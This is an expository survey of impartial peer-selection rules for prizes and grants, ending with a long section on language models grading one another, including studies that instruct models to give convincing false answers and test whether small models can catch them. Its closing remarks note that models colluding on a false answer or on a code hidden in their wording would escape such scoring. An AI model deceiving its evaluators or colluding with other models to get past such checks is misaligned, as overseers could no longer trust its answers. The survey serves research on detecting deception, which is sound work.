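In a group of four or more, an organiser can meet either requirement on its own. They can appoint one person as judge, who chooses the winner but cannot win. The winner then always has at least one nomination, but the judge loses even when everyone else nominates them. Or the organiser can name a default winner, ignore that person's nomination, and give the prize to someone else only if all the other participants nominate them. A unanimous favourite then always wins, but the default winner may win without any nominations.

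With three people, even the first requirement cannot be met. Suppose Amy nominates Bob, Bob nominates Cal, and Cal nominates Amy. If the rule picks Amy, it must still pick her when she nominates Cal instead. But then both Amy and Bob have nominated Cal, so he should win. The same argument rules out Bob and Cal, so nobody can win.

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) let people nominate as many others as they like, or nobody. They required only that the winner have at least some fixed share, even 1%, of the highest number of nominations anyone receives. No impartial rule can guarantee this without using chance. Suppose Amy and Bob nominate each other and the rule picks Amy. If Bob withdraws his nomination, he must still lose, because under an impartial rule his own nominations can't affect whether he wins. Amy then wins with no nominations, although Bob has one.

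Adding prizes doesn't help. Suppose Amy, Bob and Cal compete for two prizes. If nobody nominates anyone, one of them, say Cal, gets no prize. Now suppose Amy and Bob can each either nominate Cal or not, and nobody makes any other nomination, which gives four cases. Cal must win in the three cases where he has a nomination, because otherwise neither winner would have one. Amy's nomination can't affect whether she wins, so she wins in an even number of the four cases, and so does Bob. Adding these to Cal's three wins gives an odd total, but the total must be eight because each case has two prizes. Alon and colleagues used this argument for any number of people and any smaller number of prizes.

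### Splitting the participants in two

Alon and colleagues' partition rule assigns each person by coin toss to be either a voter or a candidate. The candidate with the most nominations from voters wins. Voters can't win, and candidates' nominations don't count, so nobody can improve their own chance of winning by changing whom they nominate.

Suppose the most popular person has 12 nominations. They have a probability of 1/2 of being a candidate. Each of the 12 people who nominated them has a probability of 1/2 of being a voter, so on average six of the nominations count. If the most popular person is a candidate, whoever wins must have at least as many counted nominations. The winner's average number of nominations is therefore at least

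1/2 × 12/2 = 3

which is a quarter of 12. The same calculation gives a quarter for any other number.

The rule performs this badly only when the whole contest has a single nomination. Fischer and Klimm (2013) proved in *Optimal Impartial Selection* that the guarantee rises to 37.5% when the most popular person has two nominations and to about 44% when they have ten. The guarantee approaches 50% as that person's nominations increase but never reaches it, because the coin excludes them half the time.

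The guaranteed share is much higher with many prizes, and it approaches 100% as the number of prizes grows. The organiser can then split people into several groups and choose the best few in each, using only nominations from the other groups. Alon and colleagues suggest about as many groups as the cube root of the number of prizes. With 1,000 prizes there would be ten groups, and about nine in ten nominations would count.

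### Taking people in random order

For a single prize, Fischer and Klimm found a rule that uses more of the nominations. Their permutation rule works as follows:

1. Put everyone in a random order. The first person becomes the provisional winner, with a score of 0.
2. Take the next person and count their nominations from people earlier in the order, leaving out any from the provisional winner.
3. If this count is at least as high as the provisional winner's score, the new person takes over. Their score is the number of nominations they have from everyone earlier in the order, now including the person they replaced.
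4. Continue to the end of the order. The last provisional winner gets the prize.

In the earlier contest, Amy nominates Bob and Cal, Bob nominates Cal, and Cal thinks Bob deserves the prize. Suppose the order is Amy, Bob, Cal. Amy starts with a score of 0. Her nomination of Bob doesn't count yet because she is the provisional winner. His count of 0 equals her score, so he takes over. Amy can no longer win, so her nomination now counts and Bob's score becomes 1. Cal has nominations from Amy and Bob. Without Bob's, Cal has one, which equals Bob's score, so Cal wins.

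The winner under each possible order is:

| Order | Cal nominates Bob (honest) | Cal nominates nobody | Cal nominates Amy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy, Bob, Cal | Cal | Cal | Cal |
| Amy, Cal, Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Bob, Amy, Cal | Cal | Cal | Cal |
| Bob, Cal, Amy | Cal | Cal | Cal |
| Cal, Amy, Bob | Bob | Bob | Amy |
| Cal, Bob, Amy | Bob | Amy | Amy |

Cal wins in three of the six orders whatever he does. If he drops his nomination of Bob, he only shifts some of Bob's chances to Amy. The rule is impartial because it uses a person's nominations only once that person can no longer win.

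Fischer and Klimm proved that the winner's average number of nominations is always at least half the highest number. No impartial rule can guarantee more. Suppose Amy and Bob nominate each other and nobody else is nominated. If the rule treats them alike, each wins with a probability of at most 1/2. If Bob then withdraws his nomination of Amy, he is the only person with a nomination, but his chance of winning is still at most 1/2 because an impartial rule doesn't let him change it. A rule that favours certain people can't do better, because an organiser could shuffle the names first and get a rule that treats everyone alike and has the same guarantee.

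This worst case involves a single nomination, and the guarantee improves in more realistic contests. According to *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023), the permutation rule guarantees two thirds if everyone makes exactly one nomination. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) shows that it guarantees nearly three quarters if the most popular person has many nominations. Olckers and Walsh add that a more elaborate method, which first samples some participants to decide how to divide the rest, comes close to 100% in that case.

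The permutation rule makes it harder to keep nominations secret, because the organiser has to process people one at a time and know who nominated whom. Under the partition rule, the organiser can pool the nominations of a whole group.

### Choosing several winners

Running a single-winner rule repeatedly to choose several people can let participants improve their own chances by changing how they rate others. *Strategyproof Peer Selection*, by Aziz, Lev and colleagues, gives the example of a raffle in which each person divides one point among the others and wins with probability proportional to the points they receive. If three people compete for two places and all divide their points equally, each has a 67% chance of winning a place. If one of them instead gives the whole point to a single rival, their own chance rises to 73%. That rival is now the most likely to win the first place and leave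 the draw, which would weaken the competition for the second.

Alon and colleagues' partition rule avoids this, but it fixes the number of winners per group in advance. If most of the best people land in the same group, some of them must lose. Aziz and colleagues' solution, Dollar Partition, uses the ratings to set how many places each group gets. Each participant divides one point among people outside their own group, and each group receives places in proportion to its points. Within a group, the people with the most points win.

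Suppose 18 people in three groups of six compete for six places. Everyone in the first group gives their points to the second, and everyone in the other two groups gives theirs to the first. The ordinary partition rule would take two people from each group, even though nobody supported the third. Dollar Partition would give the first group four places for its 12 of the 18 points, the second group two places for its six points, and the third group none.

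Participants can't win more places for their own group, because each always gives exactly one point to the other groups. If someone refuses to give any points, the organiser divides that person's point equally among the people they were supposed to rate.

The groups' quotas are rarely whole numbers. The original rule rounds them all up, so with four groups there may be up to three more winners than planned. In *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) present a version that rounds at random and always selects the planned number. In one example with five places, the quotas are about 1.220, 1.218, 1.017 and 1.545. Each group gets one place, and a draw decides who gets the fifth. Each group's chance in the draw equals the fractional part of its quota, about 54.5% for the last group and 1.7% for the third, so every group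 gets its quota on average.

This draw is necessary because, without chance, impartiality would force the number of places a group gets to depend only on its own quota. Each group would have to round its quota without regard to the others, so the total would sometimes be one too high or too low.

Dollar Partition can still select weak people when groups are uneven. If a group has one outstanding person and several weak ones, the outstanding person may attract enough points to earn the group several places, and weak members will fill the rest.

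Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020) designed PeerNomination, which doesn't use groups. Suppose 130 people compete for about 30 places, and each ranks nine others. Since 30 out of 130 is 23%, each rater nominates the top 23% of their list, or 2.08 people. The top two always get a nomination, and the third has an 8% chance of one. Anyone nominated by at least five of their nine raters wins a place. The organiser decides on each person separately, using only other people's rankings of them, so the rule is impartial.

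The number of winners varies, however. In this example it averages slightly more than 27, even when all the rankings are accurate. Mattei and colleagues correct the shortfall by raising each rater's quota by 0.13, which brings the average close to 30. The organiser must choose the correction before seeing the rankings. Otherwise, people could improve their own chances by ranking others so that fewer won, forcing the organiser to raise the quota.

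### How much accuracy the protection costs

Both teams simulated contests with a known true order and compared their rules with unprotected voting, in which the people with the highest Borda counts win. Aziz and colleagues based their simulations on a US National Science Foundation pilot in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. With 130 proposals, 30 places and four groups, the exact version of Dollar Partition picked about one more undeserving proposal than unprotected voting did on average, and two more in the worst case. The ordinary partition rule did worse than exact Dollar Partition by about one proposal.

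Dollar Partition's advantage over the ordinary rule is largest when the split is unlucky. In the worst of 1,000 runs with 25 places, it selected 20 of the best 26 proposals, compared with 17 for the ordinary rule.

PeerNomination did better than exact Dollar Partition in most of Mattei and colleagues' simulations, and it did nearly as well as unprotected voting when each person ranked nine others. It did worse when each person ranked five, because a rater could then nominate little more than one person.

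These losses seem small, especially since the simulated voters were always honest, while real voters might manipulate an unprotected vote and make its results worse. But the simulated voters were also far more accurate than real ones are likely to be. At the noise level in the main comparisons, a voter who ranked all 130 proposals would put about 98% of pairs in the right order. The agreement between ALMA's reviewers suggests that they would order only about 68% correctly. Aziz and colleagues accept that every rule does poorly when there are few reviews and no clear line between good and bad proposals.

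### Letting the number of prizes vary

Many of the impossibility results depend on the organiser having to award a fixed number of prizes. If the organiser can withhold a prize, a simple rule is to give it only to someone with more than half of all the nominations. This rule doesn't rely on chance, protects anonymity and always rewards a unanimous favourite, but nobody wins in a divided group.

The organiser can also award extra prizes. Olckers and Walsh describe a rule by Tamura and Ohseto (2014) for contests in which everyone makes one nomination. Whoever has the most nominations wins, including everyone tied for first place. A runner-up one nomination behind a single leader also wins, but only if they nominated that leader. Such a runner-up could have forced a tie by nominating someone else, so the rule gives them the prize they could have won by lying. The rule meets both of Holzman and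 Moulin's requirements in groups of four or more.

But the number of prizes can be hard to predict. If five people each nominate the next person in a circle, all five tie and win. If one of them instead nominates the person two places along, that person wins with two nominations, and the only other winner is the one who switched.

When up to two prizes can be awarded, Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm (2017) run the permutation rule forwards and then backwards through the same order. If the same person wins both times, there is only one prize. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) reports that this guarantees at least half of the highest combined number of nominations for any two people, even when the order is fixed in advance. Alon and colleagues had shown that a rule that doesn't use chance can't guarantee any fraction of that number if it must always award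 both prizes.

The Credible Subset rule protects against manipulation, but it risks selecting nobody. It draws winners at random from the participants who have a winning score or would have one if they gave no points to anyone else. An eligible person's chance of winning must not depend on how many people are eligible, since participants could influence that number. With 30 places and seven reviews each, the rule fixes that chance at 30/37, or 81%. To keep it there, the rule sometimes selects nobody, with a probability of up to 19%, which few funders could accept.

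### Conference papers with several authors

These rules assume that everyone submits one piece of work and rates other people's work. At an academic conference, papers have several authors, authors submit several papers, and some reviewers submit nothing. A random split could put a paper in one group and one of its authors in the other, and that author could then review the paper's rivals.

Yichong Xu and colleagues adapted the partition rule to this situation in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2019). The organiser links reviewers to the papers they wrote and to any others where they have a conflict of interest, such as a student's, then splits the reviewers and papers into two groups, keeping everything that is connected together. If Ann and Ben wrote one paper and Ben and Cem wrote another, all three people and both papers go in the same group. Reviewers judge only papers from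 the other group. The organiser ranks each group's papers separately and merges the two lists in a pattern chosen beforehand, so a reviewer can't move their own paper by marking down someone else's.

The main difficulty is that co-authorship can connect most of a field, so the organiser may have to stop some well-connected people from reviewing before the network separates into two groups of reasonable size. The split also prevents many reviewers from reading the papers they know most about, because close colleagues tend to end up in the same group. Olckers and Walsh mention work by Dhull and colleagues (2022) on how to divide people while losing as little expertise as possible.

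Conferences increasingly need protection against reviewers who mark down competitors. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for handling a flood of submissions, names partition rules as a defence, although its own model doesn't include this behaviour.

### Vote trading and friendship

Participants can still help each other under impartial rules, which only stop them from helping themselves. If Amy and Bob are in different groups, they can agree to give each other top marks, which improves both their chances of being selected. Aziz and colleagues suggest putting people who might collude in the same group, where they can't rate one another. This works only if the organiser knows who those people are.

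No rule that resists collusion by pairs unknown to the organiser can guarantee much better results than a lottery. Alon and colleagues proved this. Suppose 100 people compete for one prize and nobody nominates anyone. At least two people, say Amy and Bob, then have a chance of at most 1/99, since otherwise the chances would add up to more than 1. Now they nominate each other. If the rule resists pairs, at least one of them, say Amy, doesn't gain, so her chance is still at most 1/99. If she then withdraws her nomination of Bob, impartiality keeps her chance the same. She is now the only person nominated, but her chance is at most 1/99, barely more than the 1/100 a lottery would give her.

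Friendship distorts rankings even when participants have made no deal. The business owners in Amravati moved relatives up their lists, and an impartial rule would have given them no reason to stop. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies participants who most want to win themselves but otherwise want a friend to win and an enemy to lose. In its model, there is one grant to award, and everyone except the organiser knows who is needy.

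If the organiser knows which participants are neutral towards each other, the rule can let only neutral people influence a person's chance of getting the grant, because they have nothing to gain by lying. Bloch and colleagues proved that such a rule always gives the grant to a needy person, if there is one, provided that for every two participants someone is neutral towards both. This condition may fail in a small village where everyone has taken sides.

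If the organiser doesn't know who is friends with whom, no rule can both make honesty everyone's best strategy and always find a needy person. The organiser can still do better than a lottery by letting a randomly chosen participant pick the winner, or by limiting the choice to two people. The first method works at least as well as the second when everyone has two or more friends.

### Starting from a forecast of the winner

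An organiser often has some idea of who will win, perhaps from an expert or from last year's results. Cembrano and colleagues use such a forecast to improve the permutation rule by placing the favourite near the end of the order, where more of the nominations they receive will count. The other participants still can't affect their own chances, because the organiser makes the forecast before seeing any nominations.

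When people can make any number of nominations, the organiser has to decide how much to trust the forecast. A rule that guarantees 90% of the highest number of nominations when the forecast is right can guarantee only 10% when it is wrong. Cembrano and colleagues proved that no impartial rule offers a better trade-off.

The guarantees are much better when everyone makes exactly one nomination. If the organiser puts the favourite last, the winner is guaranteed to have the highest number of nominations when the forecast is right, and at least half that number on average when it is wrong. Without a forecast, the permutation rule guarantees two thirds of the highest number. For contests with up to two winners, the organiser can put the two favourites at opposite ends of the order and run the rule in both directions. This guarantees the best possible pair if the forecast is right, and otherwise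 the same one half that the rule guarantees without a forecast.

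## Language models that rate one another

People who evaluate language models also face a shortage of answer keys. Anyone can check a model's arithmetic, but an expert may need days to check a long proof, and some answers are too hard for anyone available to check. A common shortcut is to have another model grade the answers, which works only if that model can tell good answers from bad ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Each model used as a key overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones.

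Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A perfect model then scores only 80, because the judge marks it wrong on the other 20. A weaker model is right on 50 questions, all of which the judge also gets right. If it also gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the other 20, it scores 62.

### Panels in which models rank one another

An organiser can replace the single judge with a panel. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, which appeared in random order without names. The panel consisted of three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude 3 or 3.5 models, all from 2024. The researchers compared the combined rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model answers.

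They preferred the Kemeny-Young method, which picks the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the six rankings. Six models can be ordered in only 720 ways, so a program can check them all. On a mixed set of questions written by GPT-4, the correlations with the human ranking were:

| Ranking | Average per question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each measure | 0.31 | 0.37 |
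| Plain average of ranks | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Borda count | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Kemeny-Young | 0.37 | 0.57 |

Pooling clearly helped on the typical question, but the average gain was small. Averaging the ranks did no better on average than the best single model. The pooled rankings varied slightly more from question to question, although Gao and colleagues call them more stable.

The fit was much closer when the researchers averaged the results over a whole question set. Kemeny-Young then put 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the human voters for school mathematics and creative writing, 13 for graduate science and general knowledge, and 11 for a Chinese exam. It usually matched the voters better than a ranking by the models' accuracy, except in general knowledge. But six models are a small sample, and Chatbot Arena measures what people like. A confident, well-organised wrong answer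 may appeal to both voters and models.

On the mixed questions, all six models ranked their own answers higher than the other five did, by 0.43 places on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself 3.0 on average, while the others ranked it 3.9. The pattern was less consistent in mathematics, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself lower than its peers did. A model can favour its own answer without recognising it, because a misconception that led it to a wrong answer may also make that answer look right.

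Removing the self-rankings moved models by at most about 0.3 places under Kemeny-Young. Gao and colleagues attribute this small effect to the method, but a model has only one of the six votes on its own answer under any method. In a plain average, the self-ranking would have moved the newest GPT-4o by 0.07 places, compared with 0.31 under Kemeny-Young. Removing self-rankings also doesn't stop models from favouring related models. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave especially generous ratings to models from their own company, and half of this panel were versions of GPT-4o.

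PiCO (2024), an earlier system, learns how much weight to give each model's ratings. Like PeerRank, it assumes that models whose answers get high ratings are also better judges, so it too could give more weight to a shared misconception.

### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

Peer prediction can do without votes on quality. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, divide the work between three raters. A source and a target each report what they saw. An expert predicts the target's report twice, before and after seeing the source's. The expert earns the logarithm of the probability given to the target's actual report, which is a proper scoring rule. The source earns more the better the second prediction is:

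score of source = log(probability after / probability before)

If the expert gives the target's report a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.6 after seeing the source's report, the source scores log(0.6 / 0.2) = log 3, or about 1.10. If the probability falls to 0.1 instead, the source scores about -0.69.

The average score is the mutual information between the two reports, given what the expert already knows, so garbling a report can't raise it. The raters must share a prior, but the organiser doesn't have to know it, and the method needs only one item. In Schoenebeck and Yu's full payment scheme, honest reporting gives the group a higher total payment than any other equilibrium, except one where the raters relabel their answers consistently, which gives the same total.

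In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen gave all three roles to language models. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so it can act as the expert even for long written answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Several models, the participants, answer a question.
2. A separate expert model reads three earlier questions with the answers of a source and a target, followed by the new question and the source's answer. The program then measures how likely the expert is to produce the target's exact answer.
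3. The program repeats this without the source's answers and subtracts the two log-probabilities.
4. Each participant takes a turn as the source for every target, and the program adds up its scores.

With long answers, the score depends heavily on wording, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts. If the source's answer makes each of 400 words in the target's explanation 1% more likely, the source gains about 4.0 points. Raising the probability of the final answer from 0.2 to 0.6 adds only 1.1. Qiu and colleagues accept that the reasoning dominates the score, and they want to evaluate it as well as the conclusion. But the source also gains points for sharing the target's habits of phrasing.

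### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that each participant privately holds an answer, and that all participants and experts know how these answers are correlated. Honest answers and honest predictions are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

Models trained on different data may not share such a prior, so the second theorem lets priors differ. It draws them independently from one population and requires at least this many participants, and as many experts:

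(16 × (I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ)

I₀ limits how strongly any two answers can be linked, L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 - δ, no one can then gain more than ε by being the only one to lie.

If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts for a question with four possible answers. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The experiments used a handful of each, so the theorem can't explain why they worked.

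Both theorems concern only honesty, so all the models could still sincerely report the same falsehood.

Qiu and colleagues also argue that a well-informed source can teach the expert to imitate a less informed target, while the reverse is impossible. This can't be true of an expert whose probabilities are consistent. By Bayes' rule, if seeing Ana's answer triples the probability of Ben's, seeing Ben's must triple the probability of Ana's. Two participants scored only against each other would therefore always tie. With more participants, those whose answers have most in common with the others' score highest. When a small model distinguishes an honest participant from a single deceptive one, it is probably because the model's probabilities are inconsistent in some useful way.

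### Training and lie detection with small experts

The experiments drew on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers.

The researchers used four copies of the original model for this, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, which has only 135 million parameters. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. It regained most of its lost accuracy, and did better than with direct grades from SmolLM or from Mistral 7B, which is about 50 times larger. But three of the four copies were honest, so a method that favoured common answers might also have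 worked.

In the next experiments, the participants were copies of one model, some answering honestly and others instructed to give convincing false answers. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had from 0.135 billion to 7 billion. Peer-prediction scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and still worked when they were over 100 times larger. Direct grading did worse than chance when the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge.

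Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a capable expert can predict the target's answer without help, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert relies on the source, so a false answer from the source harms its prediction more.

A further test in the appendix suggests that factors other than size also matter. It paired one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. With SmolLM 360M as the expert, the honest copy scored higher on 54% to 80% of questions, depending on the participants. With Qwen2.5 7B as the expert, the range was 66% to 81%, including 75% for participants one fourteenth its size. The figure was only 44% when Qwen2.5 3B was the expert and the participants were copies of Qwen2.5 7B.

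Detecting instructed liars is also different from detecting wrong answers. The appendix reports how closely the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | -0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | -0.04 | 0.19 |
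| 7 billion | -0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The paper attributes the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that can't make a positive correlation negative. Scores averaged over whole domains matched accuracy better in technical subjects, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and -0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

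Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several models on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it requires some ground truth, and an expert that works on checkable questions may not work on the rest. The models in the main experiments all date from 2024 and are several generations old, so it is uncertain whether a tiny expert could do the same for current ones.

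### When deceptive models are the majority

The appendix also varies how many of four Llama copies are deceptive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored higher once they made up half the group. With SmolLM 360M, honest copies still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

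The researchers also asked whether one participant would gain by switching from deception to honesty while the others did not change. With SmolLM as the expert, the participant would have gained on average, however many of the others were deceptive. This is encouraging for training, where each model responds to its own reward, but it doesn't help an organiser who has to pick the honest models from a single set of scores.

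Two more tests address the worry that the method only detects similarity between copies. The size-gap trend also appeared with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and again with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

None of the deceptive models colluded, since each made up its own false answers. If models agreed on one false answer, or on a code hidden in their wording, each model's answers would be much easier to predict from the others'.

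### How often models share mistakes

If an answer helps to predict other models' answers, we can infer that it is true only if the models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

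Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models of similar size. But accurate models had especially similar errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this similarity could come from questions with a wrong official answer, where accurate models would give the same right answer and be marked wrong. A model sold by Google and one sold by Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

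Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by comparing each pair's shared wrong answers with how often other models chose those answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, they still found more shared failures than chance would produce.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. For each pair, they measured how much better the models' writing compressed together than separately, after allowing for how often each character appeared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.17 for the pairs most similar by this measure to 0.09 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers showed no such pattern. An organiser could use the compression measure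 to choose a more varied panel, but they didn't test whether it would judge better.

Models can make a useful panel even when their errors are only partly independent. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each problem separately and took the most common answer. On one mathematics competition, that answer was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from a single model. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model and 0.47 for answers from models in different families.

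A correlation of that size matters a great deal when the panel is unanimous. Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.16% of questions. In Liu's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' errors raises this to 7.0%. If each model that fails has an 80% chance of choosing the same tempting answer, all four agree on it on 2.9% of questions. The measured rates depended on the subject:

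| Test | All four give the same wrong answer | Correct when all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0% | 100% |
| Broader mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

On science questions, the models shared conventions, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. The panel's overall accuracy was 37% on the science test and 46% on the knowledge test, surprisingly low for models of this generation, so something in the setup may have caused some of the shared errors.

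*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, but an organiser without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best.

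The source-target-expert score can punish a correct answer in such cases. Suppose three models answer X and one answers Y. The expert first gives each answer a probability of 0.5, then raises the source's answer to 0.8. A source that answers X gains log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 for each of the two other models that answered X and loses 0.92 for the one that answered Y, for a total of 0.02. The source that answers Y loses 0.92 three times, for a total of -2.75, and both totals are the same whichever answer is true.

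A better expert might know that people who understand the subject say Y and everyone else says X. An answer of Y would then lower the expert's prediction of X by less. But a small model is unlikely to know about a misconception that larger models share.

### Three other ways to use agreement

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant rule to change how models judge answers. Three 7-billion-parameter models judged whether another model's answers were correct. Without retraining the judges, the method repeatedly shifted each one's probabilities towards reports that scored higher under the rule, then took a majority vote.

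Accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 60.0% with the best alternative method to 70.7%, and on a set of hard school science questions it rose from 78.0% to 87.0%. On graduate science it rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% that guessing between four options would score. The weaker judges improved most, so much of the gain may come from learning from the stronger ones. The comparison doesn't show whether a simpler reward for agreeing would have worked as well.

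The theory also assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that the models run separately. This stops the models from communicating, but it can't remove mistakes they learned from similar training data.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents GEM, a measure that uses a language model to estimate the mutual information between two pieces of writing, such as two reviews of the same paper. One version gives no credit for information that a reader could get from the paper's abstract. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed the same remedy for features that take little effort to judge. The remedy removes one known shortcut, but two reviewers who misunderstand the paper in the same way can still get credit for the information their reviews share.

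Wen and colleagues applied a related idea within a single model in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their program searches for a logically consistent set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, then trains the model on those labels. On questions about mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. But it failed to teach the model an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The method finds a distinction the model has already learned, which may not be the one the organiser wants.
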